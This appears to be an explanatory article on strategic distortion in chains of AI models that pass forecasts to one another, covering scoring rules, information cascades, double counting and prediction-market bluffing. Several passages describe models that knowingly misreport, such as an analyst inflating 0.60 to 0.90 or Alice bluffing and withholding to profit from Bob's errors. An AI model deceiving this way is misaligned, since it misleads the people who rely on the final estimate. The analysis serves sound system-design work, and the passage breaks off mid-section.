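# Strategic distortion in chains of AI models that update a shared estimate

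## How a chain of models builds a shared estimate

AI developers often link several models in a chain to work on one forecast, plan or assessment. Each model reads what the earlier ones produced, revises it and passes the result on. Most are large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Microsoft, which publishes a toolkit for building chains, recommends them for document review, data processing and multi-step reasoning. Whoever uses the final answer relies on every model to pass on its best estimate, but a model has an incentive not to if it does better by steering the later ones.

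Suppose a company is deciding whether to launch an air purifier, and will count the launch as a success if it sells 50,000 units in the first year. A researcher model looks up sales of similar products, early reviews and shop orders, and writes notes that end with a 0.60 probability of success. An analyst model reads the notes, considers price and competition, and raises the probability to 0.65. A forecaster model reads all of this and gives the manager a final estimate of 0.70. Each model's turn is a stage, and what one stage passes to the next is a handoff. A handoff can be a probability alone, a verdict, a summary or a plan.

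In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) ran almost the same chain on 100 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Its stages were research, analysis and forecasting. Claude Opus 4.6 filled all three roles under different instructions, so a chain doesn't need a different model for each stage.

### Who reads what

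The launch chain is a fixed sequence, but models can be connected in other ways. Microsoft offers ready-made sequential, parallel, group-chat and manager-led designs. They differ in what a model reads before it answers and whether it gets another turn, which affects which models can influence others.

| Design | What a model reads first | What sets the final number | Turns per model |
|---|---|---|---|
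| Fixed sequence | The handoff from the stage before, often with everything earlier | The last stage | One |
| Debate | The other models' latest answers | The answers after the last round | Several |
| Orchestrator with specialists | Specialists read their sub-question; the orchestrator reads their answers | The orchestrator | Specialists usually one, the orchestrator at least two |
| Independent ensemble | Only the question and its own evidence | An average or median | One |
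| Market | The standing estimate | The last trade | As many as the rules allow |

In a fixed sequence, the software's default settings determine much of what each model sees. Microsoft's toolkit gives each model the previous model's whole conversation, including its input, unless the developer limits it to the response. OpenAI's documentation page *Handoffs* (its term for transfers of control between models) describes a similar default, in which the new model sees the entire history unless the developer adds a filter. One ready-made filter removes the record of tool calls. With that filter on, the forecaster in the launch chain would read the researcher's claim about shop orders without the search result behind it. The testing software in *Multi Agent*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also shares the full history but removes system messages, which hold each model's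 standing instructions, so the forecaster would not see a goal written into the analyst's instructions.

In a debate, every model can react to the others. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov used three models and two rounds. In a stricter variant, the models continued until their estimates were within 0.05 of each other or three rounds had passed. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) adds a design in which models take turns appending to one shared document. If the launch team worked that way over two rounds, the researcher could write a note, read how the analyst and forecaster interpreted it, and write again.

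An orchestrator, by contrast, often works from condensed material. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the AI company Anthropic on its research feature, in which a lead model creates several subordinate models that search in parallel, each with its own working memory, and summarize their findings for the lead. The lead cannot easily tell what a summary left out. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) separates "decision roles", whose output determines the outcome, from "solving roles", which only propose answers. A model in a solving role affects the outcome through the answers that the decision role accepts. In one of the paper's workflows, an evaluator sends rejected answers back to the solving model, which has up to three turns on mathematics problems.

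In an independent ensemble, models cannot influence one another until they have all answered. Many real systems allow influence after that point. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system in which several models research a question separately. A supervisor model then reads their reasoning, looks for disagreements and may search the news again before the system computes a final probability. The forecasters cannot copy one another, but each can still influence the supervisor.

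In a market, each trader replaces the current estimate with a new one. Under a market scoring rule, the trader earns the improvement in score over the estimate it replaced. The designs also differ in measured accuracy, but in Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's test the differences were too small to show firmly that any one design was more accurate than another.

### Belief and report

A model's private belief is the estimate it would give if its answer affected only its own accuracy score. Its report is the estimate it passes on. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) base their analysis on the same distinction in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* and point out that the system collecting the reports never observes the beliefs. This definition of belief applies to language models without any assumption about their inner lives.

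*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for training a forecasting model, splits a forecast's shortfall into an information gap and a reporting gap. Suppose everything published about the air purifier supports a probability of 0.55, the articles that the researcher model happened to read support 0.65, and it reports 0.75. The step from 0.55 to 0.65 is the information gap, which arises because the model missed some of what was published. The step from 0.65 to 0.75 is the reporting gap, and it has two possible causes. The model may have misjudged its articles, so that its private belief is 0.75, or its private belief may be 0.65 even though it reports 0.75.

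Strategic distortion is a gap between a model's report and its private belief that exists because of how it affects later models or the final decision. Zhou and colleagues insist on distinguishing it from misjudgment because the usual remedy for misjudgment is calibration, which adjusts a model until events it rates at 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. Calibration improves the belief but does nothing about a model that has a good belief and reports something else.

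### Why a forecaster who believes 0.7 should report 0.7

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the outcome into a number. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she believes, and strictly proper if any other statement gives her a worse expected score. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists two such rules as the common choices for yes-or-no events. Let p be the reported probability and y the outcome, 1 if the launch succeeds and 0 if it fails.

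Brier score = (p − y)²

Logarithmic score = ln p if y = 1, and ln(1 − p) if y = 0

A lower Brier score is better, while a higher logarithmic score is better. (Some authors turn the Brier score round so that higher is better there too. The best report stays the same.)

Now let the forecaster model's private belief be 0.7. It expects success with probability 0.7 and failure with probability 0.3, so its expected Brier score for a report p is

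0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21

The squared term on the right is zero at p = 0.7 and positive everywhere else. The remaining 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the launch, and no report can reduce it. Reporting either 0.5 or 0.9 raises the expected score to 0.25. Reporting 0.7 also gives the best expected score under the logarithmic rule, about −0.61, compared with −0.69 at 0.5 and −0.76 at 0.9. A report of 1 risks a score of minus infinity under that rule.

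Many rules that look fair lack this property. Suppose the company gave the forecaster p points after a success and 1 − p after a failure. A model that believes the probability of success is 0.7 would expect 0.3 + 0.4p points, which is highest at p = 1, so it would do best by reporting certainty.

Even a proper rule protects honesty only on average. If the launch succeeds, a report of 0.9 scores 0.01 and the honest 0.7 scores 0.09. The guarantee also assumes a forecaster that looks no further than the score for the present report. The technical term is myopic, and Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, states the condition plainly: truth is the best policy provided the forecaster ignores any longer-term effects of the prediction. (It must also care only about the average score, and not about how much the score varies.)

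The forecaster at the end of the launch chain meets the condition because it reports last. Its report can't affect any later score, so if its own Brier score is all that counts, 0.7 is its best report. The same is true of the researcher if it has only one turn and no stake in what follows. In a debate or a market, it may have another turn, and its current report changes what others answer before then. Ban notes that a proper scoring rule guarantees truthful reporting only on each forecaster's last prediction.

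### Three histories behind one number

Suppose the manager receives a final estimate of 0.80, but a careful reading of all the evidence would have supported 0.60. The chain could have reached 0.80 in very different ways.

An error in the shared estimate may be inherited. Suppose the researcher model misreads 3,000 advance orders as 30,000 and reports an estimate of 0.80. The analyst and the forecaster have no other source for the order figure, so they build on it and keep the estimate. All three report what they believe. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expected this weakness in fixed sequences, because later stages would elaborate on a wrong frame set by the first.

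The forecaster's agreement may be honest herding. In this case the order figure is right, but the researcher and the analyst both overrate the product and report 0.80. The forecaster has found a rival's price cut, which on its own would point to 0.50, but it gives the two earlier answers more weight and settles on 0.80. It would have given the same answer if only its accuracy counted, so its report matches its private belief. The estimate doesn't reflect the price cut, and a later reader of the number can't tell that anyone found it.

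Alternatively, the chain may contain strategic distortion. The company's product team has instructed the analyst model to get the launch approved. The analyst privately believes the figure is 0.60, but it passes on 0.90 because the forecaster is likely to lower it. The forecaster lowers it to 0.80. The forecaster is honest throughout, but it inherits the analyst's distortion as it would any other error, so a single chain can contain both strategic distortion and inherited error.

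The manager sees 0.80 in all three cases. The Brier score doesn't distinguish them either, since it is 0.64 after a failure and 0.04 after a success in each case. A long run of launches would show that the chain is too optimistic, but any of the three faults could cause that. To tell them apart, someone has to change something in the chain and see whether the estimate changes. They could correct the order figure, hide the earlier answers from the forecaster, or delete the analyst's instruction.

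The last of these tests requires some measure of the model's private belief. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) told a model its true chance of succeeding at a task, so that they could attribute any gap between that figure and its report to incentives. This setup is artificial, because nobody can tell a working forecaster the true probability of a launch. Zhou and colleagues recorded a model's confidence first and then asked again under different payoffs, with one neutral repeat to measure how much answers shift on their own. Their method works on ordinary questions, but it assumes that the first answer reflects the model's private belief.

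### What a model can gain

Here, a model "gains" from a report if its training, its instructions or the system around it favours that report over another. Whether the model responds to the gain is a separate empirical question.

Training rewards are the most literal case. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model produce many outputs, score them, and adjust the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Ye and colleagues reward each forecast with its negative Brier score, minus a penalty for malformed output. Their model forecasts the same event on several dates, and in one version it carries a notebook from each date to the next. An early note can help or harm a later forecast, but the reward for that note doesn't count this effect, so it is myopic by construction. If developers also credited notes with the scores of later forecasts, the notes' effect on those forecasts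 would become part of the gain.

Training can also distort a model's reports without any strategy on the model's part. A common method takes a group of attempts at the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the spread. Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the average is harmless but that dividing by the spread can shift the probability that training favours, and they leave the division out. For a large group of reports clustered around 0.7, by their formula, the division moves the target to roughly 0.84, because Brier scores lie closer together after a success than after a failure, so dividing by the spread gives successes more weight. A model trained this way would be overconfident whether or not there were later models to influence.

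A prompt can also supply a gain, as the product team's instruction to the analyst did. Arghal and colleagues study a subtler version, in which a model earns a fee whenever a user hands it a task, whether or not it succeeds. Accuracy affects the model's earnings only through its reputation, since a user who has seen it fail may not hire it again.

The remaining source is a rule that selects some contributions over others. Suppose the launch chain runs several analysts and forwards only those with the highest stated confidence. An analyst's contribution now gains from being chosen, and this selection benefit arrives all at once when the report crosses the cutoff. The Brier penalty, by contrast, grows with the square of the exaggeration. Zhou and colleagues show that exaggerating by d pays whenever

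b > η × d²

where b is the selection benefit and η the weight on the score. An analyst that believes 0.70 and needs 0.75 to get through gives up only 0.0025 in expected score when η is 1. A heavier weight narrows the range in which exaggeration pays, but no finite weight closes it, because a belief can always lie closer to the cutoff. A proper score therefore guarantees honesty only when it is the whole payoff.

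Selecting among reports can also inflate an estimate, even when every model is honest. If three analysts sincerely report 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 and the system forwards only the highest, the forecaster receives 0.80.

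## Theory of herding without a wish to mislead

A chain can settle on a wrong answer even when every stage reports what it believes and the system forwards every report. Economists have studied how this happens since 1992, when Abhijit Banerjee published a model of people who choose one after another and see what earlier people chose but not what they knew. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, developed the idea independently. Everyone in these models wants to choose correctly and gains nothing from what later people do, so nobody has a reason to influence them. That rules out strategic distortion by assumption. (It also rules out copying others to protect a reputation, which is a separate motive to herd.)

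### How a cascade starts

Suppose the air purifier launch is equally likely to succeed or fail before anyone looks at the evidence. Each stage finds one piece of evidence, its private signal, which points to the true outcome two times in three. Given the outcome, the signals are independent of one another. Each stage reads all the earlier answers, "likely" or "unlikely", but not the signals behind them. It then gives the more probable answer, or follows its own signal if the evidence is evenly balanced.

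The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of success start at 1 to 1. A favourable signal doubles them and an unfavourable one halves them.

The first stage has only its own signal, so its answer follows that signal. The second stage can therefore infer the first stage's signal from its answer. If the second stage's own signal agrees, it gives the same answer. If the two signals conflict, they cancel out, and the second stage follows its own. In both cases, the second stage's answer reveals its signal.

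If both earlier answers were "likely", the odds are 4 to 1 before the third stage considers its own signal. An unfavourable signal lowers them to 2 to 1, so success is still more likely than failure. The third stage will therefore answer "likely" whatever its signal, and its answer gives the fourth stage no new information. The fourth stage then faces the same choice as the third, and so does every stage after it. This is an information cascade, which Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch define as a choice that does not depend on the chooser's private signal.

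If the first two answers differ, the signals behind them cancel and the third stage starts afresh, as though it were the first. So the stages can be taken in pairs. Both members of a pair have correct signals with probability 4/9, both have wrong ones with probability 1/9, and they disagree with probability 4/9. Disagreement only postpones the cascade to a later pair. The probability that the first matching pair is wrong is

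(1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

A long chain therefore ends in a wrong cascade with probability 1/5, and making it longer does not reduce that probability. After ten stages, the chance that no cascade has begun is below 2 percent. If someone could read all the signals directly, the probability of error would keep falling as more signals were added. The majority of 11 such signals is wrong about 12 percent of the time, and the majority of 101 is wrong less than 0.1 percent of the time.

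*Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), gives the chance of ending in the correct cascade as p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the probability that a signal is right. This formula assumes that a stage follows its own signal when the evidence is balanced. In the 1992 paper, the stage flips a coin instead. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, gives a formula that covers both rules. When p = 2/3, the coin flip raises the probability of a wrong cascade from 20 percent to about 29 percent, because the stage sometimes defers to earlier answers when it has no reason to.

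### Why the order matters and the agreement means little

A cascade depends on which signals come first. If two favourable signals are followed by two unfavourable ones, every stage answers "likely", whereas the same four signals in the opposite order lead every stage to answer "unlikely".

The agreement also rests on little evidence. In the launch example, a reader who sees a hundred answers of "likely" in a row and understands how they arose should put the probability of success at 0.80, the same as after two. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that a cascade is fragile. If the company publishes one more unfavourable signal, no stronger than the others, the odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1. The evidence is then balanced for a stage whose own signal is also unfavourable, and it answers "unlikely". From then on, answers carry information again.

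Making one stage better informed can make a chain less accurate. Suppose the first stage's signal is right 70 percent of the time, while the others' signals are right two-thirds of the time. The second stage copies the first even when its own signal disagrees, because its own signal is weaker, and every later stage does the same. The chain is then wrong 30 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent when every stage's signal is right two-thirds of the time.

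The survey recommends putting better-informed people later, so that the early answers still reveal information. It cites a Talmudic rule that judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, vote from least to most senior. This is a reason not to put the strongest model first in a chain of models that pass on only verdicts.

### What a verdict hides and a probability shows

The third stage's signal disappears because the handoff has only two possible values. Suppose instead that each stage passes on its exact probability. After two favourable signals, the estimate is 0.80. If the third stage then receives an unfavourable signal, it passes on 0.67, and the fourth stage can infer that signal from the drop.

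The table follows five stages. The first two have favourable signals and the last three have unfavourable ones.

| Stage | Own signal | Handoff as an exact probability | Handoff as a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Favourable | 0.67 | Likely |
| 2 | Favourable | 0.80 | Likely |
| 3 | Unfavourable | 0.67 | Likely |
| 4 | Unfavourable | 0.50 | Likely |
| 5 | Unfavourable | 0.33 | Likely |

By the fifth stage, the combined evidence favours failure. The chain that passes probabilities reflects this, but all five stages in the chain that passes verdicts have answered "likely". Each of the last three stages in the verdict chain privately assigns success a probability of 0.67, so its answer is honest.

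Herding makes the final verdict less accurate only in chains of five or more stages, because it takes three contrary signals to outweigh the two that started the cascade. In a three-stage chain, such as the original launch chain, the verdict always matches the majority of the three signals, so no other way of passing on the evidence would make it more accurate. The manager still can't tell how confident to be, since "likely" could mean a probability of 0.67 or 0.89.

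A handoff needs few decimal places to avoid most wrong cascades. If the stages round to the nearest tenth, a cascade cannot start until one side leads by six signals, because before then a contrary signal still changes the rounded number. A cascade that starts at a lead of k signals is wrong with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 2ᵏ), which is 1/5 for a lead of two and 1/65, or about 1.5 percent, for a lead of six.

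In 1993 the economist In Ho Lee worked out the general conditions. If the set of possible answers is finite, at least one answer is best for a whole range of beliefs, and a reader cannot see the belief change within that range. On a continuous scale where every change in belief changes the report, the reports converge on the truth. A continuous scale can still hide evidence, as in Bikhchandani and colleagues' example of one that stops at 0.75. In the launch chain, a fourth stage that follows three favourable signals would report 0.75 on such a scale whatever it had found. Bikhchandani and colleagues also warn that adding an answer can make a cascade start earlier if the new answer is an attractive middle option that people settle on too soon.

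The scoring also has to be graded. In Banerjee's model, people may choose any point on a line, but they gain only if they choose the single correct one. A small change in belief therefore gives them no reason to shift their choice slightly, and wrong cascades occur despite the continuous scale. The Brier score avoids this problem because a person's best report changes whenever their belief does.

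Unusually strong evidence can also break a herd. Suppose a later stage learns that the largest retailer has cancelled its order, and that such news is 100 times as common before failures as before successes. Even after a run of "likely" answers, the odds of success drop from 4 to 1 in favour to 25 to 1 against. The stage answers "unlikely", and later readers can infer that only strong evidence would have made it do so. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen proved in 2000 that a sequence of two-way choices reliably reaches the truth if there is no upper limit to how strong a signal can be, and that it can stay wrong forever if there is a limit. The guarantee applies to endless sequences, and according to the survey, the expected wait for a correct herd can be infinite. The theorem therefore offers little assurance for a chain of five or ten models.

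### Counting the same evidence twice

Exact probabilities preserve the evidence only if readers know how to combine them. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, studied readers who treat each earlier report as based only on that person's private signal, forgetting that earlier people also read one another's reports.

If the odds start even and each stage receives a favourable signal that doubles them, the first stage reports 2 to 1 and the second, which combines its signal with the first stage's report, 4 to 1. The third should double that to 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. If it instead treats the two reports as independent, it multiplies 2 by 4 and then by 2 for its own signal. This counts the first signal twice and gives 16 to 1, or 0.94. The error grows quickly. A fourth favourable signal justifies 16 to 1, but a fourth stage that makes the same mistake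 reports 256 to 1.

In general, stage t counts the signal of an earlier stage j this many times:

2^(t − 1 − j)

A model that double counts earlier signals counts its own only once, so the first signal has as much weight as all the later ones put together. In the five-stage example from the table, double counting would produce estimates of 0.67, 0.80, 0.80, 0.94 and 0.996. After three unfavourable signals in a row, the chain's estimate of success would be close to certainty, although the evidence supports 0.33.

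Eyster and Rabin also simulated a setting with signals of every strength and reports on a continuous scale, where readers who reason correctly always end up with the truth. Naïve readers became fully confident of the wrong outcome about 11 percent of the time. By the tenth person, 11 percent of naïve readers gave the true outcome a probability of 5 percent or less, compared with 0.2 percent of those who reasoned correctly. Eyster and Rabin proved that naïve estimates always end near 0 or 1. In *E-comment on "Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings"*, Sánchez Peña (2026) found a gap in the proof and repaired it without changing the conclusion.

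Naïve readers can even do worse than people who read nothing. In the simulation, if the penalty is the fourth power of the error, which punishes large errors more heavily relative to small ones, they would lose less by always reporting 0.5, regardless of others' reports or their own information. If the penalty is the square of the error, as in the Brier score, they do not do worse than people who read nothing.

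Eyster and Rabin show that readers who start from even odds and reason correctly can be 99 percent sure of the wrong outcome at most about 1 percent of the time. A cascade among such readers may often be wrong, but it cannot often be both wrong and nearly certain. If a chain's final probabilities are often extreme and wrong, some stage is misreading the evidence or misreporting it, though the bound cannot show which.

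Showing each stage only the latest estimate is an easy remedy for a simple sequence, at least in the model. If that estimate is exact and correctly computed, it already contains everything the earlier stages found, and the next stage only has to add its own signal. Passing on the whole conversation, as Microsoft's toolkit does by default, gives the next stage more chances to count something twice. But the full history also lets that stage check for mistakes, which are assumed not to occur in the model.

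Inference is harder when a chain branches. Suppose two analysts both read the researcher's report of 2 to 1, and each adds a favourable signal without seeing the other's work. Both report 4 to 1. A forecaster who multiplies their reports gets 16 to 1, but this counts the researcher's signal twice, so the forecaster should divide by 2 to get 8 to 1. If the analysts' reports stay the same, a *more* favourable report from the researcher should therefore make the forecaster *less* optimistic, because less of the analysts' optimism then comes from their own evidence. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) describe earlier work by Eyster and Rabin which found that correct reasoning often calls for this kind of "anti-imitation". They doubt that people fully correct for such overlap.

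### Stages that care whether later stages are right

The analysis so far assumes that each stage tries only to get its own answer right. Models in a chain might instead be instructed to help the chain as a whole, which gives them a reason to consider how later stages will react. A stage might then hide its agreement with the earlier answers to prevent a cascade.

Ali and Kartik (2011) examined this case in *Herding with collective preferences*. Their model keeps the two outcomes, the private signals and the fixed order, but a person's payoff may depend on everyone's choices. A voter, for example, may care only about which candidate wins. The main condition is that nobody ever prefers others to choose wrongly. They also assume that everyone agrees on how probable an outcome must be before it becomes the better choice.

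Herding can provably persist. If everyone else gives their best guess, giving one's own best guess is also optimal, and cascades form as before.

In the launch chain, the second stage gains nothing in the long run by answering falsely to prevent a cascade. Suppose the first stage has answered "likely" and the second also has a favourable signal. If the second stage answers honestly, it starts a cascade that will be right with probability 0.80. If it answers "unlikely" instead, the later stages treat the first two signals as cancelling out, and the chain starts afresh. The fresh start also ends in the right cascade with probability 0.80, but meanwhile the second stage and some later ones are more likely to be wrong. The false answer gives up good evidence for a chance to gather new evidence, most of which will go unused once the next cascade begins.

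Ali and Kartik's proof extends this reasoning to all payoffs that meet their conditions, but it has limits that matter for chains of models. It assumes that all signals come from equally reliable sources and that everyone knows how reliable they are. Ali and Kartik do not expect best guesses to remain optimal in every case where reliability varies. They also describe only one equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by abandoning alone. In some voting games, other equilibria use the group's information better.

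### When it helps to depart from one's best guess

The second stage's false answer fails because it conceals that stage's information, but departing from the best guess can be useful when it reveals information. Suppose the first two answers were "likely" and the third stage has an unfavourable signal. Its best guess is still "likely", with a probability of 0.67, but that answer would hide the signal. If the third stage always follows its own signal, and later stages take this into account, they can infer the signal from its answer of "unlikely".

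If all stages followed their own signals until one side led by three instead of two, the probability of ending in a wrong cascade would fall from 1/5 to 1/9. But a third stage that followed its own signal after two matching answers would be right only 67 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent if it copied them.

Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021), in *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, asked how people should behave to maximize the sum of everyone's payoffs, with later payoffs counting for less. They found that people should herd less readily than self-interested people do, but should still herd eventually. Once the evidence for one answer is strong enough, the expected benefit of another signal that might change someone's mind is smaller than the harm from the errors needed to reveal it. People who care about their successors can therefore still herd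 on the wrong answer, as Smith and Sørensen (1997) had already concluded in *Informational Herding and Optimal Experimentation*.

Smith and colleagues found that, under a condition on how signals are distributed, it is best for people to lean against whichever answer is currently more popular, by requiring more evidence before giving it. A 2005 version of *Informational Herding and Optimal Experimentation* adds that they should lean harder as the answer's popularity grows. Someone with strong evidence for the popular answer should still give it.

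According to Smith and colleagues, a scheme that rewards a person whose successor makes the same choice can induce selfish people to behave this way. In a chain of language models, that reward would be a selection benefit. People in the economic model can affect their successors only through their choices, but a language model also writes the argument for its answer. Rewarding it for being copied could therefore encourage persuasion as well as useful evidence.

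Whether a departure helps also depends on how later models interpret it. In Ali and Kartik's equilibrium, later agents ignore an answer that breaks with a cascade because they do not expect anyone to give it for a good reason. A lone dissenter therefore loses accuracy without informing anyone. The departure helps only if it follows a convention that the later models know about, for instance if the developer has told every model that the first ten will answer from their own evidence.

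The number of remaining stages also matters, because in a chain of three or four, following one's own signal cannot improve the last verdict. With five stages, if the first four ignore one another and the fifth reads them all, the last verdict is right 79 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent in an ordinary sequence. With eleven stages, the figures are 88 and 80 percent. If the manager uses only the last answer, this gain has no downside, since errors by the earlier stages do no harm in themselves. Bikhchandani and colleagues discuss the same idea as "sacrificial lambs", people who must decide without seeing what others chose so that later people can learn from them. In a chain of models, this amounts to putting an independent ensemble before the final reader.

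A contrarian answer given to help later stages is still a strategic distortion, but it is not a bluff, because readers who know the convention end up better informed. The same answer would mislead a reader who took it for the stage's best guess, so anyone checking a chain for distortion needs to know what instructions the models had.

Jain and Krishnamurthy have applied this theory to software built around language models. In the system studied in *Identifying Hate Speech Peddlers in Online Platforms* (2024), a language model condenses a user's comments into a few features, and a separate component updates a probability and chooses whether to flag the user. Later agents see the earlier decisions but not the features behind them. The paper proves that such a sequence of agents enters a cascade after finitely many steps. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (2025) extends the proof to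 agents that share a limited number of their private observations. Both proofs depend on the separate component updating the probability by the theory's rules, so they do not establish that a language model would behave the same way if it weighed earlier answers itself.

Their remedy is a switching rule. Each agent reveals its private observation while the shared estimate is still uncertain. Once the estimate crosses a threshold, agents stop revealing their observations and give their best guess, which by then is the same for all of them. The rule balances the benefit of further evidence against the loss of privacy and the delay. If neither privacy nor delay is a concern, a developer can avoid the trade-off by having each stage pass on its exact probability and the evidence it added. Each stage's honest best estimate then shows later stages what it found, so the stage doesn't need to depart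 from that estimate to inform them.

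## Theory of models that report more than once

When a forecaster reports more than once in a debate or a market, a proper score guarantees honesty only in the last report. Researchers have studied the incentives for earlier reports mainly in prediction markets, where people trade on the probability of an event. Their theory assumes that forecasters work out the consequences of every report, which language models may not do.

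Most of this work uses a payment rule proposed by the economist Robin Hanson. Under his market scoring rule, whoever replaces the standing estimate earns

S(new report) − S(previous report)

where S is a proper score for which higher is better. With the Brier score turned round, a reporter earns the amount by which the squared error falls. Suppose the air purifier launch starts at an estimate of 0.50, and the three models raise it to 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. If the launch succeeds, the researcher earns 0.09, the analyst 0.0375 and the forecaster 0.0325. If it fails, they lose 0.11, 0.0625 and 0.0675. The payments always add up to the improvement from the starting estimate to the final one, so extra reports do not raise the company's maximum cost.

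The rule rewards honesty from anyone who reports only once. Such a participant cannot change the previous report's score and can only improve their own, which is proper and so has its highest expected value when they report what they believe. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) explains that this guarantee fails for participants who report again, because they can lead others into errors with their first report and later profit from correcting them.

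### A bluff that pays

In the simplest case, Alice reports, Bob reports, and Alice reports again before everyone learns the outcome. Researchers call this the Alice-Bob-Alice game, and the players can be people or models. Bob has only one turn, so he reports what he believes. Alice is also honest on her last turn, but she may not be on her first.

Suppose the company is testing a prototype that works only if both its filter and its fan work. Each works with probability 1/2, independently of the other, so the estimate starts at 1/4. Alice has tested the filter and Bob has tested the fan. Alice found that the filter failed, so she knows the prototype will fail. A stake in what the company does with the estimate would give her another motive to distort it, but she has none.

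If Alice is honest, she lowers the estimate from 0.25 to 0 and earns 0.25², or 0.0625. Bob has nothing to add, and she earns nothing on her second turn.

If Alice leaves the estimate at 0.25, Bob raises it to 0.5 if the fan works and lowers it to 0 if it doesn't. Alice then earns 0.25 by correcting 0.5 to 0, or nothing if the estimate is already 0, for an average of 0.125.

She can also report 0.5, as though the filter worked. She loses 0.1875 by doing this, because the squared error rises from 0.0625 to 0.25. If Bob trusts her, he reports 1 when the fan works and 0 when it doesn't. Alice therefore has an even chance of earning 1 by correcting his report to 0. On average she earns 0.5 − 0.1875, or 0.3125, which is five times what she earns by reporting honestly.

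Waiting is a case of holding back, and the false report of 0.5 is a bluff. The final estimate is 0 in all three cases, so a record of final estimates would show nothing wrong. But if the company stopped the process after Bob's turn, it might act on an estimate of 1 for a prototype that Alice knew would fail.

Alice's extra profit comes from Bob. If the final estimate includes everything Alice and Bob know, their combined earnings depend only on the starting estimate and the outcome. Ban proves that Alice therefore maximizes her own expected reward by minimizing Bob's. Here, her bluff makes Bob lose 0.25 on average.

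### When Bob expects the lie

The payoff of 0.3125 depends on Bob's trust. If Alice reported 0.5 whatever she had found, and Bob knew it, he would ignore her report and raise the estimate only to 0.5 when the fan works. Alice would then lose 0.0625 on average when the filter has failed. But if she stopped bluffing, Bob could trust her again, and bluffing would again benefit her.

Chen and colleagues solved a version of this game with two coins and the logarithmic score. They restricted Alice to being honest or acting as though her coin had come up heads. In equilibrium, with fair coins, she bluffs a third of the time when her coin shows tails. Bob allows for this, so when she acts as though she has heads and his own coin shows heads, he raises the probability of two heads to 0.75 instead of 1.

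In the same calculation with the Brier score, Alice bluffs on 41 percent of the occasions when the filter has failed, and Bob goes no higher than 0.71. When the filter has failed, she now earns 0.0625 whether or not she bluffs. Her advantage comes when the filter works. She honestly reports 0.5, Bob goes only to 0.71 because she might be bluffing, and she gains by raising the estimate to 1. Her average over both test results is 0.084, compared with 0.0625 if she were always honest and Bob knew it.

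If Alice may also wait, she can do better still. Suppose that after her first turn Bob thinks the filter works with probability m, and the estimate stands at m/2. He will move the estimate to m if the fan works and to 0 if it doesn't. Either way he moves it by m/2, so his expected gain is

m² ÷ 4

If Alice reveals nothing, m stays at 1/2 and Bob's expected gain is 0.0625. If she is honest, m becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability and his expected gain rises to 0.125. Because the square grows faster as m increases, any information from Alice raises Bob's average gain and lowers hers. She does best by waiting, which earns her 0.125 with either test result. In this example, Bob's suspicion therefore stops Alice from bluffing, but she still has a reason to withhold information.

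Gao, Zhang and Chen (2013), in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, prove a general version for the logarithmic score. When the players' evidence is independent, as with the filter and the fan, Alice reveals nothing on her first turn in any equilibrium. (Their proof excludes cases in which one player's evidence can make the other's irrelevant.)

Bluffing is more of a danger when readers follow a rule of thumb instead of reasoning about motives. In *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, Ghoneim and Williamson (2012) give an example in which Bob adds 0.1 to the probability of whichever outcome the current estimate favours. His own view is 0.7, Alice's is 0.4, and the estimate starts at 0.50. If Alice moves it to 0.51, Bob reports 0.8 instead of 0.7. Under the logarithmic score, she expects to lose 0.004 on that move, but her expected gain from the final correction rises from 0.192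 to 0.382. A language model that treats 0.51 as a "yes" and 0.50 as a toss-up would be just as easy to mislead.

### Longer chains

Longer sequences can be analysed as sets of three-turn games. Suppose a researcher, an analyst and a forecaster, all models, debate in that order for two rounds. The analyst and the forecaster both report between the researcher's two turns, so the researcher can treat them as a single Bob who has both models' evidence. For the analyst, Bob is the forecaster and the researcher combined. Chen and colleagues use this reduction, working backwards from the last reports. Ban proves that everyone in a fixed schedule will report honestly and promptly if the players in every three-turn game within it would do so.

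A developer can therefore look for pairs of turns that affect the same reward. If one language model fills several roles but the developer rewards each role separately, a later role's corrections don't increase an earlier role's reward. But two different models that share a reward can act as a single Alice, with one misleading Bob and the other correcting him.

### Symptoms and ingredients

Whether Alice gains by misreporting depends on how her evidence relates to Bob's. Chen and colleagues compare two cases. In one, the signals are independent given the outcome. For example, suppose a batch of products is made from either good or poor materials. In the first month, 1 percent break if the materials are good and 10 percent if they are poor, and each buyer sees only whether their own product breaks. The market is used to predict the quality of the materials, and the breakages are a result of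 that quality.

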